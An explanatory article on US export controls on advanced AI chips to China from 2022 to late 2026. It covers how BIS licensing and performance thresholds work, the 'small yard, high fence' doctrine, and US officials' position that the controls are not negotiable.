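# The US position that chip export controls on China are not negotiable

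## Chip export controls and who decides them

From October 2022 to January 2025, under President Joe Biden, the US government held that its chip export controls on China were not negotiable. An export control forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Biden's officials wrote several to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. They told Beijing that they would explain these rules but would not relax them in exchange for anything. They also refused to include chips in the official talks on AI risks that the two governments opened in Geneva in May 2024. Donald Trump's second administration has kept most of the controls and bargained over some. Much of the argument about the position concerns what a control stops in practice and who has the power to change it.

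### What the chips do

Most advanced AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. The leading designer is the Californian company Nvidia. Its product names appear throughout the history of the controls, starting with the A100, followed by the H100 and H200 of the "Hopper" generation, then Blackwell and Rubin.

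An AI language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To train one, a developer runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats this until the predictions stop improving. Nearly all of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split among many chips working at the same time. The work has to be split because one chip would take too long. For example, if a training run takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and one chip can sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ of them a second, a single chip would need about 8,000 years, while 20,000 chips would need about five months if they shared the work perfectly.

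The chips never share the work perfectly because they must keep passing results to one another, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. The speed at which memory can feed the processor matters too, which is why export controls later covered high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor). When BIS, the US export control office, described its aims in January 2025, it treated large clusters of advanced chips as necessary for training the most advanced models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The same chips also run finished models for users, so a shortage limits how widely a country can use AI as well as what it can train.

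### From listing to licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, controls exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS is small for its workload. It had 585 funded positions in 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

BIS describes items by their technical properties on the Commerce Control List and states which destinations require a licence for each. An exporter checks its product against the list, then checks the country, buyer and intended use, any of which can trigger a licence requirement. If it needs a licence, it applies to BIS. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application, and each recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case is escalated through a dispute process, and BIS then records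 the decision. BIS can attach conditions to a licence and may send officers to check on the buyer before or after the goods ship.

The other departments have less say than this outline implies. GAO found that they lacked ready access to all the relevant information on applications, and their officials told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without asking them. BIS said those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

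The review policy decides most cases. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Under "case-by-case review", they start with no fixed answer. BIS can switch between the two without taking anything off the list. It did so for Nvidia's H200 in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, and it expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal. A presumption of denial therefore works very nearly as a ban, because it deters applications as well as leading to refusals.

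The most advanced chips are made abroad, mainly in Taiwan, so export controls limited to US-made goods would achieve little. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, US jurisdiction covers US-origin goods wherever they are, anything that leaves from US territory, and foreign-made goods with more than a minimum share of US content, usually 25 percent. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also covers some goods with no US content, if the maker used certain US technology or equipment to produce them. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American machinery or software, so the rule lets Washington restrict sales of chips that never enter the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that BIS applied the rule to the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2020,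 which put any firm in the world that used US tools to make chips for Huawei under US export controls.

### The Entity List and the Unverified List

Some controls apply to particular buyers, through the Entity List of foreign organisations that the US government believes act, or might act, against its national security or foreign policy. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. An interagency committee decides which organisations to add or remove. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, the chipmaker SMIC since 2020 and the memory maker YMTC since 2022, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* notes.

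Companies can get around a list of names by reorganising. Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government in November 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS never listed Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers.

The Unverified List is milder. BIS adds a firm when it cannot confirm what the firm does with US goods, often because BIS officers could not inspect it on site. The firm can still buy US goods, but exporters can no longer use licence exceptions to supply it, and they need a signed statement from it before shipping goods that require no licence. BIS added 31 Chinese organisations on 7 October 2022, the day it issued its first broad chip rules. *A Seismic Shift*, an early analysis of those rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, overstated the effect when it described the 31 as unable to receive anything under BIS's jurisdiction.

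### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

Before October 2022 the US mostly went after particular Chinese companies. The rules of 7 October applied to the whole country, and CSIS called them the most expansive export control action in decades. They had four main parts:

- Chips above a set level of performance, and computers containing them, now needed a licence for China.
- So did a wide range of goods on their way to a Chinese supercomputer.
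- Chipmaking tools for factories producing advanced chips in China faced a presumption of denial.
- "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and companies, could no longer help such factories without a licence, even if the tools they worked with were not themselves under control. At least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip firms were US citizens and had to consider which to give up, the job or the passport.

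BIS issued these as "interim final" rules, which bind exporters before the public comment period ends. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), one reason BIS gave was the risk of stockpiling, because buyers would have learned from a long consultation what to order before the rules took effect.

The new rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, partly because of the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia quickly slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

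The October 2023 revision replaced link speed with a measure of computing power relative to a chip's size, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also added more chipmaking tools and extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the revision extended the requirement to 43 countries as well. The December 2024 revision added high-bandwidth memory, more tools and chip-design software to the controls, created two more foreign direct product rules and put 140 more names on the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Unveils New Semiconductor Rules Against China* (2024).

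Nvidia's reply to the 2023 revision was another chip for China, the H20, which has less raw computing power but plenty of fast memory.

### Who decides

The executive branch issued all of these rules. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, which lets BIS list items, require licences and change its rules without prior notice or public comment. Both the 2022 controls and the 2026 relaxation for the H200 rest on that act. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, says an administration can change the controls at whim.

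The H200 case shows the president's own role. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the US would allow the chip into China. BIS issued the rule implementing this five weeks later, on 13 January 2026, according to its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

Under Biden the central figures were Jake Sullivan and Gina Raimondo. Sullivan, the national security advisor, ran the National Security Council staff, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the White House. Raimondo was the secretary of commerce, whose department contains BIS. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security on Sullivan's staff, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation at Geneva.

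Under Trump, the officials who regularly negotiate with Beijing include Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, whose office conducts trade talks. Bessent both negotiates with China on AI risk and leads a department that shapes the chip controls. In September 2026 he met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng for talks related to AI safety, with Greer present, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Two months later BIS published a major chip rule with a notice that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

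The departments also disagree at times. That November, Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ETV Bharat. If Trump was right about the motive, diplomacy was already affecting enforcement, whatever the formal position on bargaining.

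### The controls in December 2026

Most of the Biden administration's chip export controls are still in place. In September 2026, The Korea Times described the October 2022 restrictions as largely intact, and they have not been loosened since.

The US now considers exports to China of chips up to the level of the H200, but still bars the more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips. BIS reviews applications to send the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from the United States to China case by case. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that the exports will not cause shortages for American customers, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the volume shipped to customers in the US, and that an independent US laboratory will test the chips. Applications to ship chips from third countries, or to Chinese companies' operations outside China, still face a presumption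 of denial.

US permission to sell chips to China has not led to steady sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Beijing also limits the trade. The Financial Express article *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

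The newest control limits Chinese companies' ability to rent chips abroad. A company that could not import chips could still pay to use them in, say, a Malaysian data centre. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than roughly 750 H100s or H200s, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last week in office and that was never enforced.

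Controls on chipmaking tools have changed least. In mid-2026 ChinaTalk found no substantive update to them since December 2024. Congress may soon update them. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that party leaders and committee chairs have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The bills, none of which is law yet, would bar Blackwell-class chips from China by statute for at least 18 months, require a way of tracking exported chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on tools.

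The Entity List still covers only the organisations it names. BIS tried to close that gap on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but it suspended the rule six weeks later. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. In return, China suspended its own export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

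## "Small yard, high fence" as a rule for what to control

Biden's officials called their rule "small yard, high fence," meaning they would control few technologies but control them strictly. The rule also helped them refuse to bargain, because a government that withholds only a few dangerous technologies can plausibly claim that it has nothing to trade away. That claim gets harder to believe as the list grows to include more ordinary commercial goods.

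### From Gates to Sullivan

The idea began as an argument for controlling less. Robert Gates, President Obama's defence secretary, wanted to overhaul the Cold War export control system. Gates (2010), in *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security*, recalled that when he was at the CIA in the 1980s, the list of controlled technologies was so long that the agency wasted effort tracking things sold at Radio Shack, a chain of electronics shops. He saw little sense in licensing every latch and lug nut for an F-16 after approving the export of the whole aircraft. He proposed "higher walls" around fewer, more critical items, and a tiered list that would move items to lighter controls as they became less sensitive.

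A White House fact sheet from the same day gave the goal as building "high walls around a smaller yard" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2010). Around the same time, William Reinsch, who had overseen export controls at the Commerce Department under President Clinton, called for "higher fences around a smaller number of items", according to FreightWaves' *‘Higher fences’ for fewer controlled exports*. Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, two specialists on Chinese technology policy, usually get the credit for the modern wording, which they used in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018.

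Sullivan was applying the phrase to Biden's policy by October 2022, and he explained it more fully the following April at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (Sullivan, 2023), he said the restrictions covered "a narrow slice of technology" and a few countries intent on challenging the US militarily. He said they would stay focused on technology that could "tilt the military balance", and he rejected Beijing's description of them as a "technology blockade". When he returned to Brookings in October 2024, the moderator called "small yard, high fence" a "now famous phrase" that some people had applauded and others criticised (Brookings, 2024).

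Gates had used the phrase to argue for removing harmless items from a long list of controlled goods, but Sullivan used it to defend new controls on commercial chips that American companies had been selling to China.

### From a fixed gap to the largest possible lead

Sullivan announced the aim of the new controls on 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the first chip rules. Until then, he said, the US had used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in key technologies. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips. The White House's published text does not contain the words "yard" or "fence".

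Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the one before. If the US always lets China buy chips two generations old, Chinese buyers will always get a quarter of the best available speed. If the US instead freezes the limit at the speed it allows today, their share falls to an eighth after one generation and a sixteenth after two without any new rule, unless they can make or smuggle something better. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note from July 2025, calls this fixed limit "freeze-in-place".

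Sullivan also pointed to Russia, whose chip supply the US and its allies cut off after it invaded Ukraine. He said this had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces, as well as keep a weapon out of its hands.

Reinsch, by then at CSIS, took the speech as a retreat from the policy he had promoted. In CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, he warned that abandoning higher fences around fewer items could take the US back to the Cold War, and that the high-tech companies it relied on for innovation might suffer most. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official whose law firm's clients included companies affected by the new rules, was friendlier to the change. He called the speech "transformational" in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, an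 interview that Schneider and Zhang (2022) published four days after the rules came out. He thought that China's use of commercial technology to modernise its army called for a new idea of national security, and that BIS had tailored the rules well and was not pursuing a "broad decoupling agenda".

The two men were partly talking about different things. Wolf was right that the October rules targeted a fairly specific set of products. Reinsch was looking at the aim, and if the aim is the largest possible lead, officials have no reason to stop adding products later.

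### Sullivan's four questions

Sullivan set out his tests for the yard in October 2024, when the first chip rules were already two years old. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, said that officials asked themselves at least four questions:

- Which sensitive technologies are, or will probably become, foundational to US national security?
- Where does the US have a distinct advantage that competitors will try hardest to close, and where is it behind and therefore open to coercion?
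- How far could competitors replace the US technology at once, with their own products or with a third country's?
- How broad a coalition could the US build around the control, and could it hold that coalition together?

Only the first is about danger. The second is largely about whether the US has a lead to protect, and the last two are about whether a control would work.

Advanced AI chips passed the first two easily in 2022, since they had military uses and American companies led in designing them. Allied support was less certain. BIS imposed the chip controls alone and said it would replace them with multilateral ones if other governments agreed. In April 2023 Sullivan said key allies had followed suit.

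The argument that China lacks substitutes for US chips has since weakened, though China was still far short of replacing Nvidia in mid-2025. Rhodium Group reported US government estimates that Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, while other forecasters expected 700,000 or more. Nvidia had shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips by July.

The list leaves out the cost to American companies, an omission Reinsch had already noted in the 2022 speech. It also has no test for taking a technology out of the yard, whereas Gates's tiered list had a built-in way to remove items. The 2022 aim left little use for such a test, because if the goal is the widest possible gap, even a chip well behind the best is worth withholding.

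### Two reasons for the same controls

Officials said chip controls were meant to deny China particular military uses and to preserve a general US lead in AI and the computing behind it, often giving both reasons in the same document.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, improve electronic warfare, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. BIS had already acted on the nuclear concern in 2015, when it put four Chinese organisations on the Entity List over supercomputers that it linked to nuclear explosive activities.

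BIS justified extending the controls from four organisations to the whole country by pointing to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. Many of the older controls applied only if an exporter knew its goods would go to a forbidden use. BIS argued that fusion made this hard to know, so it needed controls that did not depend on the exporter's knowledge.

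Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, gave both reasons in one briefing. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), she repeated Sullivan's words about the largest possible lead and said the new measures were meant to achieve exactly that. She later listed the military and surveillance uses and called them the considerations behind the rule.

Janet Yellen, Biden's treasury secretary, made the clearest case that the measures did not have an economic purpose. In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, delivered in April 2023, a week before Sullivan's first Brookings speech, she said they were "not designed for us to gain a competitive economic advantage" or to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. She accepted that they might have economic effects, but said the US would not compromise on its security concerns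 even when this hurt its own economy.

Denying military uses is consistent with what Yellen said and with "narrow" controls. Officials can ask whether a given chip would help to design a warhead or guide a missile, and leave it uncontrolled if it wouldn't. The aim of keeping a general lead sets no such limit. Memory, chipmaking tools, design software, engineers and rented computing all affect how far ahead the US is, so any of them could be controlled. A lead in AI is also a commercial lead. Wolf, who supported the rules, said that the overwhelming majority of uses for the items they covered were commercial. If the US keeps China as far behind as possible in advanced computing, it will hold back China's technological modernisation, whether or not it intends to.

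The best defence of Yellen's statement is that a government can foresee an economic effect without seeking it. Wolf found nothing in the rule to suggest a purely economic goal, and he explained how ordinary chips connect to weapons. Modern weapons depend on advanced computing, which depends on advanced chips, which depend on certain tools and software and on people to service them. The further back in this chain the controls reach, the more civilian goods they cover. Yellen may well have been right about the motive, but BIS cannot use the motive alone to decide how far back the controls should go.

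### Three Nvidia chips and two sets of thresholds

BIS had to turn these aims into numerical thresholds. Under the 2022 rule, according to Kendler, a chip needed a licence for China only if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia's A100 barely met both of the rule's thresholds, with 312 trillion operations a second and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. The A800 kept the A100's computing power, but its slower links took it outside the rule. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that such chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

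The 2023 revision replaced link speed with two measures. "Total processing performance" is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on. The old threshold of 300 at 16 bits becomes 4,800 on this scale, and the A100 and A800 both score 312 × 16 = 4,992. "Performance density" is that score divided by the processor's area in square millimetres.

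The rule limits performance density because a buyer can link many weaker chips together to match a strong one. BIS could have stopped this by lowering the performance threshold to 1,600 for every chip, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the lower threshold would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Newer designs fit more computing into each square millimetre, so density separates them from older ones.

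For chips meant for data centres, the 2023 rule created three levels:

- A full licence, if performance is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more.
- Advance notice to BIS, if performance is between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92.
- No licence for anything weaker.

Nvidia built the H20 to fit the third level. It performs about 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its density is about 2.9, below 3.2.

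| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence, had it existed | No licence |

So each time, the limit was set just below a particular product's specifications, and Nvidia then designed another product that fell just outside the controls. BIS based the 2023 thresholds on how useful a chip was for training the most advanced AI models. It linked those models to warfare, including automatic target recognition, hypersonic missile guidance and cyberattacks, but no threshold corresponds to any of those uses. The thresholds measure general AI capability, which is what an official would measure to protect a lead.

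The H20 is a poor chip for training large models but a good one for inference, which means running a finished model for users. Biden's officials left it on sale. The Trump administration told Nvidia by letter in April 2025 that the chip needed a licence, then assured the company in July that it would grant licences. It did not publish a rule with new thresholds for either decision. The H20 belongs inside the fence if the controls are meant to limit China's use of AI in general, but not if they are meant to stop China training the most advanced models. Rhodium Group argued that H20 sales would help China to spread AI through its economy, especially in manufacturing and logistics. That is a good reason for a control if the aim is a general lead, but it is hard to reconcile with Yellen's promise.

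### The dispute over the yard's growth

By the end of Biden's term, many critics thought the yard was no longer small. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued this in *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (The New York Times, 2024). In his view, Biden had two conflicting goals, to transform the geopolitics of technology and to avoid upsetting the global economic order, and was falling short on both. Gertz expected Trump to use Biden's tools at full force. He was about half right, because Trump's officials prepared wider controls in some areas but relaxed the limits on the H20 and later the H200 chips.

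In early 2026, Paul Triolo, a technology consultant and fellow at the Asia Society, argued in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that officials had never properly defined "advanced", had done no cost-benefit analysis of the 2022 controls, and had let the yard spread over whole supply chains, from semiconductors to wind turbines and batteries.

The part about wind turbines is overstated. In September 2022, Sullivan said leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy was a national security imperative, but he was describing a strategy that included public investment and recruiting talent. His examples in the passage on export controls were advanced logic and memory chips.

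Triolo's argument about "advanced" is stronger. In October 2022 BIS set the line for advanced logic chips at the 16- and 14-nanometre manufacturing generations, when the leading factories were already producing at 7 and 5 nanometres (smaller numbers mean newer generations). A fixed line also covers more products each year as chips improve. In 2022 Kendler could say that the chip measures covered only the most advanced chips and supercomputers in existence. By December 2025 the same approach was keeping the H200 from China, though Triolo put that chip more than 18 months behind the best. BIS was aware of the problem. In 2023 it exempted gaming chips below a score of 4,800 so that the new thresholds would not catch more of them over time. It did not do the same for data-centre chips, and a policy of freezing China in place gave it no reason to.

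Officials replied that they were still being selective. In 2023, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad, hurting American industry and leaving a gap for foreign suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage and intended its own to be as focused as possible. It also replaced one catch-all provision with a list of named categories. A year later, Sullivan told an audience at Brookings that the yard was small and that he was not looking to expand it "needlessly".

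This reply has some merit. Controlling the A800 did not enlarge the yard, since BIS was only repairing the fence. That is harder to argue for the weaker data-centre chips and powerful gaming chips that BIS began controlling at the same time. CSET noted that the 2023 thresholds caught many chips beyond those needed to train the most advanced models, and headed that part of its analysis "A Bigger Yard". "Needlessly" is also a weak limit, because an official who wants the largest possible lead will nearly always be able to find a need.

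Some critics instead thought the policy was too narrow. In Brookings's collection of responses to the 2023 speech, Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, argued that limiting a few technologies was not enough and that the US had to decouple its economy from China's.

Triolo proposes returning to a sliding scale. He would review the thresholds regularly and count only chips at about the level of Nvidia's Rubin generation, or the later Feynman, as cutting-edge. Rhodium Group warned that if the scale moved up whenever Chinese chips improved, Beijing would gain twice by backing its own chipmakers, since each advance would also push Washington to relax its limits. This objection applies less to Triolo's version, which would follow the industry's best products rather than Huawei's. Rhodium also doubted that any partial relaxation would now persuade China to stay dependent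 on American chips, after three years of being cut off from the best ones.

### Breadth and the refusal to bargain

Officials who refuse every trade over a control must believe that lifting it would harm US security more than any Chinese concession could make up for. That is easier to believe of chips for a supercomputer that simulates nuclear explosions than of a gaming card, and the US government's own rules reflect this difference. In 2023, BIS required only advance notice before an exporter could ship Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card to China, but it applied a presumption of denial to the H100. Because BIS grades its controls by importance, Beijing can ask the US to lift the least important ones.

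The numerical thresholds cause a similar difficulty, because a threshold of 4,800 is a judgement and BIS revised its thresholds a year after first setting them. An official who tells Beijing that security cannot be traded may then have to explain why security requires a threshold of 4,800 rather than 5,000.

The officials have two possible defences. The first is that the controls work as a set. If the US withholds chips but sells the tools to make them, China can build its own, and if it leaves one kind of chip uncontrolled, buyers will turn to that. A control that looks trivial alone may therefore be needed for the others to work. This argument is sound in principle, but someone still has to show that each control is needed. Triolo denies that the controls on memory chips are. He would lift them altogether because, he argues, they have harmed American toolmakers, helped Chinese ones and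 served no security purpose.

The other defence is that the US needs the largest lead it can get, so every relaxation is a loss. That supports a blanket refusal, but it gives up the claim that the controls are narrow, and it invites Beijing to answer that their real purpose is to hold back China's economy. The US could also give up a little of its lead for something more valuable, so refusing to negotiate is a judgment that nothing China might offer is worth the loss.

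China has since begun to justify its own controls in the same way. Triolo quotes a senior Chinese trade official who said in October 2025 that China could not have its rare earths "coming back to us in missile guidance systems". That reason names a single military use, so it is narrower than the goal of keeping the largest possible lead. But the licensing system is much broader, and since April 2025 it has covered seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which civilian manufacturers also need.

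## What officials meant by "not up for negotiation"

Biden's officials spent many hours discussing export controls with Beijing while insisting that they were not negotiating. Both can be true, because a government has at least four ways to respond when another government complains about one of its controls:

- It can explain the control, by setting out what the rule covers and why it exists.
- It can discuss enforcement, such as when its inspectors may visit a buyer's warehouse.
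- It can revise the control on its own judgement, in either direction, because the technology or its view of the danger has changed.
- It can trade the control, by changing it in exchange for something it wants.

No US official published such a list, but it matches what officials said. They explained the chip controls to Chinese ministers, discussed inspections with them, and revised the rules in 2023 and 2024 as they saw fit, refusing only to trade the controls for something in return.

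It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether officials have revised an export control or traded it for something, since in both cases a rule changes and officials give a reason for it. Twice in 2023, BIS removed Chinese organisations from its lists within days of a high-level meeting, and both times some observers saw the removal as a favour to Beijing.

### Raimondo in Beijing

Raimondo gave the bluntest refusal when she visited Beijing in late August 2023. Chinese leaders asked that the US relax its export controls on technology with possible military uses and that Biden withdraw an order restricting American investment in Chinese companies that might do military work (McDonald 2023, *Gina Raimondo's double message to China*, Associated Press). "Of course, I said no," she told reporters.

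According to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2023), Raimondo also raised Beijing's effective ban on memory chips from the American company Micron, and the two sides discussed China's limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Beijing had justified the Micron ban by saying the company failed a security review. So Raimondo was pressing China over one of its security restrictions while refusing to bargain over American ones, and she came home without any commitments. A government that won't trade its own controls can still ask others to drop theirs, but it has less to offer in return.

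The two governments agreed on new ways to talk. The US Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Minister of Commerce* describes two of them. A "commercial issues working group" of officials and company representatives would meet twice a year to "seek solutions" on trade and investment. An "export control enforcement information exchange" would instead "reduce misunderstanding" of US national security policies. A senior US official told reporters that the exchange would meet at least once a year and would let each side ask how the other's controls worked. The official said it was not a policy dialogue and that the US would not use it to bargain over its policies.

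Commerce also chose, perhaps deliberately, a representative who was not responsible for chip thresholds. Matthew Axelrod, who led the American side, ran export enforcement at BIS, and his staff nominated organisations for the Entity List. Kendler's half of the bureau wrote the rules and issued the licences.

He met Chinese officials at their commerce ministry on 29 August, the day after the two governments announced the exchange. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* reports Raimondo's account of the meeting. She said the Americans had made clear how they expected end-use checks to work. In these checks, BIS officers visit a buyer to confirm that it has the goods and is using them as promised. She also said they had explained that the US was "not targeting China" but "certain behavior". That is hard to reconcile with the October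 2022 rules, which required a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in China, however it behaved.

Little is known publicly about what the exchange did after that. China's commerce ministry said in April 2024 that the two sides had agreed to give it "full play" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). That September, Axelrod praised Chinese authorities for being more helpful with end-use checks since the coronavirus lockdowns ended (The Star, *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers*, 2024). But when he looked back on his three years in the job, he described new enforcement groups with the G7, with Japan and South Korea, and with four English-speaking allies, and did not mention the exchange with China (Axelrod, *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*, 2024). He evidently did not count it among his main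 achievements, but the omission doesn't mean that it had lapsed, because those groups exist to catch people who evade controls.

It certainly did not slow the rules down. BIS issued the October 2023 revision less than two months after Raimondo's trip.

### The lawmakers' objection

Ten days before Raimondo met her Chinese counterpart, four Republican members of Congress urged her not to set up a working group with China on semiconductor controls, which Bloomberg had reported the trip might produce. They were Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House select committee on China, Representative Young Kim and Senator Bill Hagerty. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Hagerty (2023), they called it "deeply inappropriate" for the official in charge of export controls to let China influence them "in any manner", including through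 working groups. They wrote that US policy "should not be up for negotiation, period."

The lawmakers objected even to a formal channel for discussing export controls. They considered it a concession in itself, because China had for years "dangled" working groups in front of American officials as though it were giving something up. They also saw nothing to gain from one, because they believed China would never abandon its military-civil fusion policy or give American inspectors meaningful access to Chinese facilities. They asked Raimondo to declare publicly, before she left, that export controls were non-negotiable.

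The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the letter, according to Air Freight News. Raimondo in effect answered it from Beijing: "We are not compromising or negotiating on matters of national security. Period." This was close to the declaration the lawmakers wanted, but she still set up the channel, which had a more modest name than "working group" and dealt only with enforcement. It is unclear whether the letter influenced her, as she had already said that the chip controls were not open for debate.

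The lawmakers were too pessimistic about access, at least about the number of checks. In *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, Axelrod (2023) told Congress in December 2023 that China had allowed no end-use checks for more than two years before October 2022, and that BIS had completed more than 130 in the year after. He credited BIS's threat, announced in October 2022, to penalise companies whose governments held up its inspections. The exchange first met when that year was nearly over, so it can't explain many of the checks.

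That supports the lawmakers' doubts about dialogue, which some people who had worked on the controls shared. Former Commerce officials said in Inside U.S. Trade's *Former officials* that the exchange probably had limited upside for the US, although they disagreed about whether to hold it. But the lawmakers' rule that China may not influence the controls "in any manner" would also forbid talks about enforcement. American officials need those talks because BIS cannot inspect a warehouse in China without Beijing's permission.

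### The wording in 2024

On the same day that Raimondo turned down China's requests, she reported good discussions about AI "guardrails and safety". Before the two governments held their first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the White House said the refusal would apply there too. "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation," a senior official told reporters, according to a Reuters story in BusinessLIVE. The same official ruled out technical collaboration and joint work on frontier research. The US kept chips off the agenda even though its delegation included people from the Commerce Department who knew about them.

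In June, Chhabra, who had helped lead the delegation, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the AI channel was "not a venue" for negotiating technology protection measures, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. He described it as a place to exchange views on risk and safety, and a line to keep open for when the two sides might need it. Taken literally, his statement covers only the AI talks and doesn't rule out bargaining over chips elsewhere. But Raimondo had also refused to negotiate in the trade talks, which left China with no obvious forum for bargaining over the controls.

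Sullivan's account of his August 2024 talks in Beijing is among the clearest on record of how an official can explain a control at length without trading it. He held 14 hours of meetings on subjects from Taiwan to Gaza, and afterwards a CNBC reporter asked him about the technology restrictions. Sullivan did not call them non-negotiable. He said he had laid out the "small yard, high fence" approach, explained why the US needed some targeted restrictions, and complained about China's own measures. He called the discussion "a vigorous give-and-take", by which he clearly meant an argument rather than mutual concessions. He said the two sides had not agreed on parts of it, but that it was valuable to hear each other's concerns and explain what the US was and wasn't doing.

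In October 2024, Raimondo spoke by phone with Wang Wentao, China's commerce minister. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s Call with Minister of Commerce of China*, she repeated that US national security "is not negotiable". Delaney reported in *US tells China hi-tech trade limits are ‘not negotiable’* that Raimondo had defended the trade rules themselves as not negotiable.

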